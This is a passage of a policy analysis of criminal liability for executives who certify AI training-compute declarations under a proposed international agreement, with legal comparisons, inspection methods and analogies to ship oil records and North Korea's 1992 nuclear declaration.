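| Before she signed | Knowledge required | Recklessness enough | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had visited the warehouse | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
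| A manager told her there was almost certainly another site, and she ordered him to stop looking | Probably guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The finance chief told her that one region hadn't reported its chips, and she didn't follow it up | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| It never occurred to her that a site might be missing, and she ordered no check | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Two teams counted the chips separately, and staff hid the warehouse from both | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |

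The executive who stopped the search is probably guilty even where the law requires knowledge, at least in the United States, where courts treat someone as knowing a fact if she believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The executive who ignored the finance chief did less than that, but she took a risk. In English law, a person is reckless if she unreasonably takes a risk she is aware of.

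A recklessness offence would reduce executives' incentive to know as little as possible, but they can fairly object that anyone who certifies 50,000 chips is aware of some risk that the list is wrong, so a loosely worded offence could cover every signer. Clause 2 of the draft therefore covers only substantial risks. The officer can also protect herself by writing in Schedule D, the certificate's list of checks and discrepancies, that one region hasn't reported. Inspectors then know about the gap, and she hasn't misled anyone.

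Ben, the officer whose staff copied last year's utilization rate, is harder to classify. If he knew they had copied it, he was probably reckless. If he assumed they had measured it, he was merely careless, and neither clause applies.

Under strict liability, an executive who signed a false certificate would be punished whether or not he knew it was false. There is a precedent in US food law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, because rats had contaminated food at its Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the contamination, but not that he knew about it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct it. Park was fined $250.

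A small fine may be reasonable for an executive who failed to keep rats out of a warehouse, but a long prison sentence would be unreasonable for an officer whose staff deceived her, and few careful people would agree to sign on those terms. Strict liability suits the company better. The regulator could fine it for any materially false certificate, regardless of what anyone knew, while prison would be limited to officers who knew the certificate was false or took an obvious risk that it was.

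### Filing nothing

Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is headed "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports", but its criminal penalties apply only to people who do certify. Other rules have to cover an officer who files nothing. An AI law that copied section 906 would have the same gap, and an executive hiding a training run would be safer filing no certificate than signing a false one.

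Under US tax law, willfully failing to file a return carries up to one year in prison, and willfully filing a false one carries up to three. A similar difference in an AI law would be fair to an officer who is merely late, but too lenient for one who stays silent to conceal a training run. Clause 4 therefore raises the maximum to ten years if the officer meant to hide a violation. Without waiting for a trial, regulators should inspect a company immediately when its certificate is missing, and halt its training if it doesn't respond within a few days.

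National law could also fine the company for each day of delay. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate, would create a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI systems and would fine developers at least $1 million for each day they fail to comply.

### The law in six jurisdictions

No country in the table has a crime written for AI compute certificates. The table lists the nearest existing offences, and the last column gives a judgement about whether they would cover such a certificate without new criminal legislation.

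| Law | Who is liable | Mental element | Longest prison term | Would it cover an AI certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: false statements and perjury | Whoever makes the statement | Willful falsehood | Usually 5 years | Yes, if it went to a federal agency |
| England and Wales: Perjury Act 1911 | Whoever makes the statement | Knowing and wilful falsehood | 2 years | Yes, once a statute required it |
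| UK: Online Safety Act 2023 | Named senior manager | Failure to take all reasonable steps | 2 years | No |
| UK: Companies Act 2006, statement on audit information | Directors | Knowledge or recklessness | 2 years | No |
| Germany: false assurance about company accounts | Legal representatives of certain listed companies | Intent, or gross carelessness | 5 years, or 2 for gross carelessness | No |
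| China: false or missing disclosure | People directly responsible, and controlling shareholders | Intent | 10 years | Probably not |
| Japan: false securities reports | Whoever files, usually the company's representative director | Intent | 10 years | No |
| EU: AI Act | The company | Intent or negligence | None | Only partly, through fines |

The United States could prosecute soonest. Its general false-statement law covers lies about any matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, whether or not the speaker is under oath. If the certificate includes the words "under penalty of perjury", prosecutors can also use the perjury statute. Under either law, a certificate sent straight to an international treaty body might not count as a statement to the federal government, so officers should file with a national agency, which would pass the certificate on. The false-statement law also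 requires willfulness, and since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that this means the speaker knew that lying was unlawful. Prosecutors can easily prove this if the executive signed directly beneath a warning about prison.

The Perjury Act would also apply without much new law, because it covers false statements in certificates and reports that an Act of Parliament requires. Its maximum sentence of two years seems low for hiding a run above the ceiling.

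The Online Safety Act is more useful as a model for choosing the signer. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can demand information from an online service and require it to name a senior manager who could reasonably be expected to ensure that it complies. If the company then knowingly or recklessly gives Ofcom materially false information, the manager commits a separate crime if she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it, even if she didn't know the information was false. In the warehouse example, a court could convict the executive who ordered no check under that rule, but only if someone whose knowledge counts as the company's had lied or been reckless.

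The Companies Act contains the wording closest to the draft certificate's. Directors must state that, as far as each of them is aware, there is no relevant information that the company's auditor lacks, and that each has taken all the steps she ought to have taken to find out. A director commits a crime if she knew the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was, and failed to take reasonable steps to stop the board from approving it. The offence can therefore apply to a director who knew she had not made the inquiries she should have.

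German law has punished false assurances about company accounts as a separate offence since 2021. Parliament raised the maximum sentence from three years to five after the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company that reported €1.9 billion which probably never existed. It also made it a crime to give a false assurance through gross carelessness, which goes further than the US certificate. But executives give the assurance only "to the best of their knowledge". Under a literal reading of that phrase, a careless executive who believed false accounts has told the truth. An AI certificate should avoid the phrase if the law punishes carelessness.

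China's false disclosure offence covers false financial reports to shareholders and the public, and failures to disclose other important information that companies must by law publish. A confidential report on chips probably falls outside it. Since March 2021, the maximum sentence for especially serious cases has been ten years in prison. To convict a company's registered legal representative, prosecutors must show that she was directly responsible for the false disclosure, not just that she held the position. Naming her as certifying officer would help them show this, provided she also had access to the logs. Chinese courts do imprison senior executives for such crimes. In 2021, a court in Foshan sentenced Ma Xingtian, the former chairman of Kangmei Pharmaceutical, to 12 years for false disclosure, market manipulation and bribery.

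In Japan, a false statement about an important matter in a listed company's annual report carries up to ten years in prison, while a false report on the company's internal controls carries up to five. An AI law could likewise punish a false list of checks in Schedule D less heavily than a lie about the results, although the false list may be the only lie that prosecutors can prove.

Of the jurisdictions in the table that do not threaten prison, the EU has the largest market. The Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a Commission request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, but shareholders would pay it, and the executive responsible might already have left.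 The EU cannot imprison anyone itself, but it could pass a directive requiring member states to make false certification a crime, as it has for insider dealing.

The countries also differ over whether a company can commit a crime. In the United States, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Japanese law allows courts to fine a company up to ¥700 million for a false annual report, in addition to punishing the individual. In the UK, a company is guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within her authority. German law reserves criminal punishment for individuals, so companies pay administrative fines. In China, a company can commit only crimes for which the law makes companies liable. Chinese courts usually punish the individuals responsible for false disclosure without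 fining the company, because a fine would hurt the shareholders a second time.

### The right not to incriminate oneself

An officer who knows about a forbidden run may be confessing to a crime if she signs the certificate truthfully. If she signs falsely, she commits another crime, and if she refuses to sign, she draws attention to herself. She could argue that the law is forcing her to testify against herself.

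In the United States, the Fifth Amendment would partly protect an executive who refused to sign a certificate because it might incriminate her. The Supreme Court held in 1927 that a bootlegger could not refuse to file a tax return, though he might have objected to answering particular questions. In 1968, it gave more protection to professional gamblers, who had to register for a tax when gambling was a crime almost everywhere. It did so because Congress had aimed the duty at people it suspected of crimes. A compute certificate is closer to the tax return, since most of the companies that file it will be doing lawful work. The company has no right against self-incrimination, and an employee who holds its records must hand them over even if they incriminate him.

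None of these cases protects someone who lies. In 1998, the Supreme Court refused to excuse even a simple false denial to a federal investigator. The officer may be able to decline to certify clause 5, which states that no other run took place, but she can't sign it knowing that it is false. Instead of signing, she could file the statement of refusal proposed for other disputes, which should count as a reasonable excuse.

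European human-rights law suggests a different solution. Inspectors investigating the drinks company Guinness required its former chief executive, Ernest Saunders, to answer their questions, and prosecutors read his answers to the jury at his trial for fraud. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this made the trial unfair. The UK Parliament then restricted the use of such answers in criminal trials, except in prosecutions for giving false answers.

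An AI law could adopt that compromise. Prosecutors could not use a truthful certificate against the officer who signed it to prove an earlier breach, but they could use a false one to prove that she lied. They could still prosecute the earlier breach using logs, emails and witnesses. The protection should not cover evidence that investigators find by following up the certificate, or an executive could make herself almost immune by confessing first.

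### Officers abroad and reluctant prosecutors

The law should apply to anyone who certifies to the national regulator, wherever she signs. The US perjury statute explicitly covers statements made abroad. A state can also prosecute its own citizens for what they do in other countries, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to extend their criminal law this way. China's criminal law generally covers its citizens abroad, though prosecutors may drop cases where the maximum sentence is three years or less.

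A country can have jurisdiction over an executive and still be unable to bring him to trial. In 2018, Japanese prosecutors charged Carlos Ghosn, the chairman of Nissan, with understating his pay in the company's annual securities reports. Ghosn denied the charge, and in December 2019 he fled to Lebanon. He is a Lebanese citizen, and Lebanon doesn't extradite its nationals. In 2022, a Tokyo court fined Nissan ¥200 million and gave another executive, Greg Kelly, a suspended sentence, but it never tried Ghosn.

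The countries that matter most to an AI agreement would have the same difficulty. The United States and China have no extradition treaty. China doesn't extradite its own citizens, and Germany extradites its own only to other EU countries and international courts. Extradition also usually requires the act to be a crime in both countries. Harrow's founder, who lives in a country outside the agreement, would probably be safe there if that country had no comparable offence, but he would risk arrest whenever he travelled to a treaty state.

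Article I of the draft agreement obliges states to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in countries outside the agreement. That could justify pressure on the founder's host country, but it doesn't require states to hand over an executive for lying about chips.

Prosecutors may also decline to bring a case against an executive living in their home country. German prosecutors must in principle pursue any crime for which they have sufficient evidence, although the law allows many exceptions. American, English and Japanese prosecutors have wide discretion. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires states to criminalise the bribery of foreign officials, is meant to limit such discretion by forbidding members to let national economic interests influence prosecutions for that crime.

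The ban on considering economic interests when enforcing foreign-bribery law has had mixed success. In 2006, the UK dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems' dealings with Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating on counter-terrorism, and the House of Lords upheld the decision because it rested on national security. In February 2025, President Trump paused new investigations under the US foreign-bribery law, arguing that enforcement made American companies less competitive. The Justice Department resumed them in June with narrower priorities. Governments care about winning in AI at least as much as about arms contracts, so a similar ban probably wouldn't be enough for an AI agreement.

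### What a treaty could harmonise

A treaty could set a minimum standard and leave the rest to each country, since countries would not sign one that required them all to adopt the same criminal code. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, for example, requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, but lets countries without corporate criminal liability, such as Germany, sanction companies in other ways.

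The agreement should at least require states to give a named officer the duty to certify compliance. States should also have to make it a crime to knowingly certify something false or misleadingly incomplete, and a separate crime to deceive the officer who signs. They would also have to penalise the company in some way. They could choose whether to criminalise reckless certification, since countries define recklessness differently and some have no exact equivalent.

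The treaty could leave sentencing to national courts but require each country to set a maximum prison term of at least a given length. The EU's directive on market abuse does this for serious insider dealing, requiring member states to provide a maximum of at least four years. Four years would be a reasonable starting point for the treaty. The UK would have to go above the two-year maximum in its existing offences, and the crime would meet the one-year threshold for extradition in many treaties.

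States should also have to extradite an accused officer or bring the case before their own prosecutors. Those prosecutors may decide not to charge, so the treaty could require the government to explain any such decision within, say, 90 days. The treaty body couldn't overrule that decision, but it could increase inspections in a country that repeatedly declined to prosecute well-documented lies.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

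The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would punish people for building or deploying forbidden systems. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the introduced text defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition is narrower than the one in the sponsors' earlier summary, which included systems that only matched human performance.

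The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times the draft agreement's ceiling, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell these systems.

The bill would prohibit much more than finished superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would outlaw systems that leading developers already have. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that other traits include the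 capacity to deceive humans and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence would set a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026), and its criminal penalties cover recklessness, according to Reason. Sanders and Casar's summary also proposes a "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Another bill, which would ban exports of AI technology to China, would require prosecutors to prove that the violation was willful (U.S. Congress, 2025).

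A recklessness standard is harder to justify in the Sanders and Casar bill than in a law on certificates. An officer can find out whether her company owns a fifth warehouse, but an engineer may have no reliable way to find out before training whether a model will be able to deceive people. Under the bill, he could face prison for taking that risk. Supporters could reply that this is the bill's purpose, since people who can't rule out a dangerous capability shouldn't train the model.

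These accounts describe penalties for building, possessing and deploying systems, not for lying about them. But Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the new department before development. The general false-statement law would already make a knowingly false plan a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The bill would therefore create some of the same liability as a certificate, but it would not designate an executive to sign or require anyone to state that no other run took place.

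A country could have both kinds of law, but it would have to set the sentence for each with the other in mind. Suppose an executive has already broken a ban that carries 20 years in prison, lying about it carries another 10, and she puts the chance of discovery at one in four. If she considers only expected prison time, she faces 0.25 × (20 + 10) = 7.5 years if she lies and 20 if she confesses. Without a lighter sentence for confession, the law would have to punish the lie with more than 60 years to make lying the worse choice. It would be more realistic to reduce the sentence for a prompt confession to well below 7.5 years, or to improve the inspectors' chances of finding the violation.

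Cappelletti notes that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It would also direct the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. If Congress passed the bill before any such agreement existed, the United States would already have criminal penalties for what the agreement bans, and the law implementing the agreement could focus on the reports.

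## How inspectors use a signed certificate

A signed certificate helps inspectors because it records what an officer claimed on a given date, so later evidence can contradict it. If inspectors find a warehouse that the officer left off her list of sites, she can't change her account to fit the discovery.

The implementing law would have to lay down what happens between the signature and a trial. One possible procedure, with invented deadlines, is:

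1. The officer files the certificate with the national regulator, which gives treaty inspectors access to it.
2. Inspectors visit a sample of sites and compare what they find with the schedules.
3. If something doesn't match, they order the company to preserve the relevant logs, model files and messages.
4. The company has five working days to explain the discrepancy in writing, and the certifying officer signs the explanation.
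5. If the explanation holds up, the officer corrects the certificate and the matter ends. If it doesn't, or the company refuses to answer, inspectors investigate further.
6. If the evidence suggests that somebody lied, the regulator refers the case to the national prosecutor.
7. The regulator reports any discrepancy still unresolved after 30 days to the treaty body, whatever the prosecutor decides.

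The signed explanation gives inspectors another dated statement to test. When evidence stays ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, from requests for clarification through focused investigations and more intrusive checks to a temporary shutdown of the clusters. They also suggest partial penalties, so a violator can't build up a large breach from many small, doubtful ones.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists events that could trigger closer scrutiny, including a missed report and computing patterns that don't fit the declared work. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires chips to be switched off if the treaty body can't get enough assurance about their use. It also requires a state that discovers a run above the thresholds to halt and report it.

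### Oil record books on ships

MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, generally lets a ship discharge oily water from its engine room only after filtering it to 15 parts of oil per million. Larger ships must record each transfer and disposal of this waste in an oil record book. The officer in charge signs each entry, and the ship's master signs each completed page.

Port inspectors read the ship's record book and then check the engine room. If an entry records 20 cubic metres passing through a filter in four hours, and the filter can handle only 2.5 cubic metres an hour, the entry can't be true. Inspectors also measure the tanks and look for hoses that bypass the filter.

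The United States generally can't prosecute a foreign ship for dumping oil in the middle of the Atlantic, but it can prosecute the ship for bringing a false record into an American port. In *United States v. Jho* (2008), a chief engineer argued that any false entries in the ship's oil record book had been made outside US waters. A federal appeals court held that the duty to maintain the book includes having an accurate one when the ship arrives in port. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove where the oil went into the sea. A knowing violation carries up to six years in prison.

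The tanker *Kriti Ruby* is a well-documented case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator and Owner of Oil Tanker Plead Guilty and Are Sentenced*, the crew discharged oily waste through the ship's sewage system in 2022 and left the discharges out of the book. They hid most of the pumps and hoses in a sealed space before Coast Guard inspections. Two Greek companies paid a fine of $3.375 million and another $1.125 million to a conservation foundation, and accepted five years of monitored probation. The chief engineer, who admitted falsifying the book, got time served and a $5,000 fine. (At least some of the waste went into the sea near a New Jersey terminal, so this was not purely a case of pollution on the high seas.)

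Individuals sometimes go to prison. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that the crew of the *P/S Dream* pumped waste overboard for three days on the way to New Orleans in 2023, and that a court sentenced the captain to eight months in prison. Senior managers had known about the plan.

Who can be convicted depends on how the duty is worded, as it would with an AI certificate. In 2016, an appeals court overturned a chief engineer's conviction for failing to maintain the book, because the regulation put that duty on the master. Prosecutors can instead charge an engineer with deceiving the master. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Environmental Crimes Bulletin* (2026) describes a second engineer who pleaded guilty in May to causing his ship's master to present a false book in Philadelphia.

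Many of these cases begin with information from a crew member. US law lets the court pay up to half the fine to whoever gave the information that led to the conviction. Marine Link's *Ship Owner Fined, Whistleblower Rewarded* (2007) describes a case in which a crew member received $250,000 of a $500,000 fine. That is probably more than a junior seafarer earns in ten years. *Cases under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPs)*, a list compiled by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, includes a case in which a crewman gave inspectors photos and video of the altered pipes.

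An AI law could copy the award, though an engineer at an AI company has a much better-paid job to lose. Baker and colleagues propose paying it only when inspectors can confirm the allegation independently, which discourages false allegations. The prosecutions are evidence that this kind of case can be won, but we can't tell from them how many false books go undetected or whether most officers keep honest records.

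### North Korea's declaration of 1992

North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) its first declaration of nuclear material on 4 May 1992. According to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all of it in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from making it. The two should have matched, but by July it was clear that they didn't. The mismatch implied that North Korea had both plutonium it hadn't declared and waste it hadn't shown. The agency's head, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council that the waste and plutonium were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA (1993)). Inspectors couldn't tell from the samples whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

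Blix also said that reporting errors are common and that inspectors normally clear them up, but this time the explanations failed. The agency asked to examine two sites that looked like waste stores. Officials had already visited one of them and seen what appeared to be a one-storey building, but satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower floor. North Korea replied that the sites were military and objected that the agency was using information from another country.

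The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the rest of the sequence. The agency formally demanded access on 9 February 1993, and North Korea refused. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. The board based that finding on the refusal of access, so it did not have to prove how much plutonium was missing.

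The Council voted in May to invite North Korea to comply. A year later, North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed evidence of the reactor's history. A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze the known plants in return for two new reactors and fuel oil, and put off full inspection for at least five years. The deal broke down in 2002, when North Korea cut the agency's seals and ordered its inspectors out, and four years later North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) concludes that the agency never managed to verify the original declaration.

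A state, rather than an executive, made the declaration, so a national court had no signer to try. Measurements revealed the problem within about two months, but the formal finding took another nine months. In that time, 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the draft agreement's ceiling. Inspectors under an AI agreement would therefore need the power to have chips switched off while a dispute is unresolved.

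### Comparing an AI certificate with the evidence

Inspectors should look for the computing used to train a model rather than the model itself, because the computing is harder to hide. A model with 20 billion parameters fits on a memory stick, but a training run at the ceiling takes about 700,000 chip-hours and, at 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, nearly 900 megawatt-hours of electricity. Plutonium is similar. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms are no bigger than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

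| Evidence | What inspectors compare | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Serial numbers in the racks with Schedule A | Sites that nobody listed |
| Power records | Metered energy with the hours listed as busy or idle | What the chips computed |
| Job logs | Recorded jobs with Schedule B | Jobs that staff deleted or mislabelled |
| Partial rerun | A repeated sample of a listed run with its saved results | Runs missing from the list |
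| Staff interviews | What employees remember with the schedules | A small group that agrees to lie |

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that physical inspection takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Cameras and meters would have to cover the time between visits.

For a partial rerun, the company saves copies of the model throughout training. Inspectors choose a segment at random, load the copy saved at its start, repeat the training on the declared data and check whether the result is close to the next saved copy. If a share f of the segments is false and inspectors rerun k of them, then:

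chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 5% of the segments are false, inspectors have a 64% chance of catching at least one by rerunning 20 segments, and a 95% chance by rerunning 60. If the run has 1,000 equal segments, rerunning 60 uses 6% of its compute. These odds assume that a rerun always exposes a false segment, but Baker and colleagues warn that a company may be able to fake results that pass. The reruns also need a data center that both sides trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

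Interviews need less equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest letting an employee privately read the parts of a declaration that concern her work. Even if she knows nothing about a violation, she might notice that a cluster she repaired in May isn't listed. All interviews would last the same length of time, so the company couldn't identify an informant by how long she stayed.

### One discrepancy with two explanations

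Suppose a certificate for the second quarter lists 512 H100s, in 64 servers, as idle from 3 to 23 May, but the inspectors' meter shows the servers drew an average of 540 kilowatts over those days. At this site, 64 idle servers draw about 128 kilowatts and 64 busy ones about 576, so the chips were evidently working. In 20 days they could have performed about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 35 times the approval threshold.

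Inspectors order the company to preserve its records. They then ask what the servers were doing, without yet revealing the meter reading, so that nobody can tailor an explanation to it.

In the innocent version, the network linking the servers had failed, and technicians were running full-power stress tests while they repaired it. The scheduler showed the servers as out of service, and a clerk entered those hours as idle. The repair invoice, test logs and steady power draw support this account, and two technicians interviewed separately describe the same tests. Without the network, each server could have performed only about 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP on its own, which is below the approval threshold. Inspectors run the same test on one server, and its power use matches the May recording. The head of compute moves 245,760 chip-hours from "idle" to "testing", and nobody has committed a crime.

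In the guilty version, the network carried heavy traffic throughout. The scheduler's records for those days are missing, and a storage system holds a new model dated 22 May. Inspectors also find a message of 2 May in which a research manager asks the head of compute to list the servers as out of service "until the run finishes". She agreed, and signed the certificate on 30 July. The meter reading proves that the certificate was false, and the message proves that she knew it was when she signed.

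There may also be no way to tell. If routine deletion erased the logs before anyone asked for them, inspectors should count all the hours as unexplained, even though a prosecutor would probably have no case. Counting them could put the company over its limit.

### Who may see the certificate

The inspectors who approve runs under the draft agreement come from both the United States and China, so Chinese officials could read an American company's certificate. A list of runs could reveal the company's methods and plans. A list of sites is less sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that an enemy could use it to choose military targets, but that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

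The company could keep the detailed schedules on its own premises and, on the day of signing, send the treaty body only a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered it. Inspectors would read the schedules on site and check them against the fingerprint to confirm that they had not changed since signing. The draft agreement similarly protects training code and data by providing for supervised, logged access and forbidding inspectors to take storage devices away.

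A trial is harder to keep confidential, because the defendant must be able to challenge the evidence. Judges can seal exhibits and restrict who sees them, and prosecutors can often base the charge on less sensitive evidence. For example, they don't need to show a jury any training code to prove that an officer left a warehouse off the certificate.

### Inspection evidence in court

Evidence that persuades an inspector may not be admissible in court. The MARPOL treaty partly addresses this problem. It lets inspectors copy an entry from the oil record book and have the master certify the copy, which courts must then accept as evidence of the facts stated in the entry. An AI agreement could include the same rule for certificates and their schedules.

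The inspectors' own findings need more support in court. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't rely on a laboratory's written report unless the defendant has a chance to question the analyst. A treaty inspector may be a foreign official with legal immunity, whom a court can't compel to testify. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors immunity but lets the head of its inspection body waive that immunity where it would impede justice. An AI agreement should require inspectors to testify. It should also have an official of the host state witness every count and copy, so that a local witness can testify too.

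When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required a warrant for any inspection that the site's owner refused. For challenge inspections, which follow another state's accusation, the warrant must be a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. If the same rule applied to an AI agreement, a signed certificate that conflicts with a meter reading would help establish probable cause.

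Intelligence is the least usable evidence, since the agency that collected it may refuse to explain how it did so. Inspectors can still use it to decide where to look, and prosecutors can rely on what the inspectors then find. Defence lawyers will ask how often a classifier is wrong, so statistical evidence is better used to start an investigation than to prove a crime.

### Signers who stop talking

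Criminal penalties could make interviews less useful. An officer facing ten years in prison will bring a lawyer, who will usually tell her to say nothing. Some officers will also obstruct the investigation. According to Whistleblower Network News, one ship's officer admitted that he held meetings to tell his subordinates to lie to the Coast Guard, and that he prepared a document to discredit the whistleblower.

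The law could give honest answers in interviews the same protection as truthful certificates. Inspectors should speak first to technicians and finance staff, who haven't signed anything and have less to fear. When inspectors then interview the officer who signed, they may only need to ask which documents she read beforehand. If she still refuses to answer, the company should have to supply the information from its records, because her silence could otherwise block the inspection.

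### When a government won't prosecute

A national prosecutor may refuse the case, especially if the government approved of the run. Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to judge whether it did. A host government should usually learn of a violation before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report one suggests that it was involved.

Under MARPOL, any country whose port a ship visits can examine the ship's oil record book and prosecute if it is false, even when the ship's home country does nothing. An AI agreement could likewise require a company to file its group certificate in each treaty state where it has chips or sells AI services. A false certificate would then be an offence in several countries, and the signer would risk arrest in all of them. A government could use this power to harass a rival's executives, so the treaty might allow these prosecutions only after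 its technical body had confirmed the discrepancy.

That safeguard could fail. The draft agreement lets the United States and China each veto the technical body's decisions. The body's executive council, which at first consists of those two states, must approve challenge inspections by consensus. This seems to let either government block an inspection of its own companies. Each government should at least lose its vote on discrepancies in its own country.

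### Immunity for prompt correction

The proposed protection for officers who correct honest errors on time should be immunity from prosecution, including for recklessness. The company could still have to pay for the extra inspection.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has a comparable policy for companies that find their own violations. If they disclose one within 21 days, before the agency or anyone else has found it, and then fix it, the agency reduces or waives penalties and generally doesn't recommend criminal charges against the company. It can still recommend charges against individuals, so an AI law would have to go further to reassure the person who signs.

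An officer who lied should qualify for the reduced sentence if she confesses before inspectors have found the discrepancy and also stops the run, preserves the logs and gives inspectors control of the model. If she confesses after they have asked about the discrepancy, she should get only the ordinary credit for cooperating. To settle any dispute about which came first, the confession or the discovery, inspectors could send the treaty body a sealed, dated note of each discrepancy before contacting the company.

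Waiting is risky because the officer can't know when inspectors will find the problem. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, they have a 27% chance of finding it within three months. If discovery leads to a ten-year sentence, a three-month delay exposes her to an average of 2.7 years in prison.

A correction filed in one treaty state should count in all of them. Otherwise an officer who confessed at home could be arrested abroad for the same certificate, and her lawyer would advise her not to file a correction.

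## What two decades of financial-report certification show

American executives have been signing certificates about company accounts since August 2002, so financial reporting offers the most evidence on what an AI compute certificate might achieve. Researchers have studied whether investors learned anything from the certificates and how often regulators punished false ones. The evidence on whether signing made executives more honest is weaker.

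### The sworn statements of 2002

On 27 June 2002, a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of the largest US companies to swear that their latest reports were accurate and complete, or to explain under oath why they couldn't. The order, which covered companies with revenue above $1.2 billion, created something close to a natural experiment. The SEC (2002) listed 945 companies, though most later studies count 947.

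About 690 of them had to file by 14 August. According to the SEC, executives at 16 companies did not certify, and one company, which was in liquidation, neither filed nor obtained an extension. But Griffin and Lont (2003) report in *Taking the Oath* that only 334 certificates clearly met the requirements by the end of 15 August, and that SEC staff needed more analysis or information for the rest.

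To find out whether the signatures told investors anything, researchers looked at share prices. They used event studies, which compare a share's return on a given day with the return its past behaviour would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Researchers estimate α and β from returns in earlier months. If a share with an α of zero and a β of 1.2 rises 3% on a day when the market rises 2%, its abnormal return is 0.6%, or 60 basis points. Consistently positive abnormal returns on the day executives signed would suggest that investors had learned good news.

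Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 companies with the August deadline. They found no significant price reaction when executives certified, and none on 15 August for companies whose executives had failed to certify. Trading volume and volatility didn't change significantly either. Most of the companies that failed to certify were already in well-known trouble, and Haslem told Yeager, in *FSU researcher*, that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad."

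A sworn statement might tell investors more about a bank than about other companies, because outsiders find it hard to value a bank's loans and trading positions. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 42 companies that own banks and found an average abnormal return of 30 to 60 basis points on the day each one certified. The gains were larger at banks with more of these hard-to-value assets.

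In a 2005 revision covering 40 banks, Hirtle estimated the total gain at 85 to 100 basis points, or up to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion. She added each bank's return on its own signing day to its return on 31 July, when the first two banks certified and investors may have inferred that the others would too. The best evidence that the signatures caused the gain is that the next 25 largest banks, which the order didn't cover, gained nothing on those days.

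However, the two versions differ on when the gain occurred. In the 2003 version, the signing-day return was statistically significant and the other banks' return on 31 July was not. In the 2005 version, after changes to the data and sample, the reverse was true. The result is fragile because it changed between drafts and depends on a few dozen banks and a single day in July.

Chang and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, looked beyond banks and found that companies whose executives certified had positive abnormal returns on average. They argue that the oath made disclosures more credible and narrowed the gap between what managers and owners knew. Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation*, also report a positive reaction, for 833 companies. But their average standardised return is 125, when most values should fall between −2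 and 2 if certification had no effect. This looks like a calculation error, so the study adds little evidence.

### Why the studies disagree
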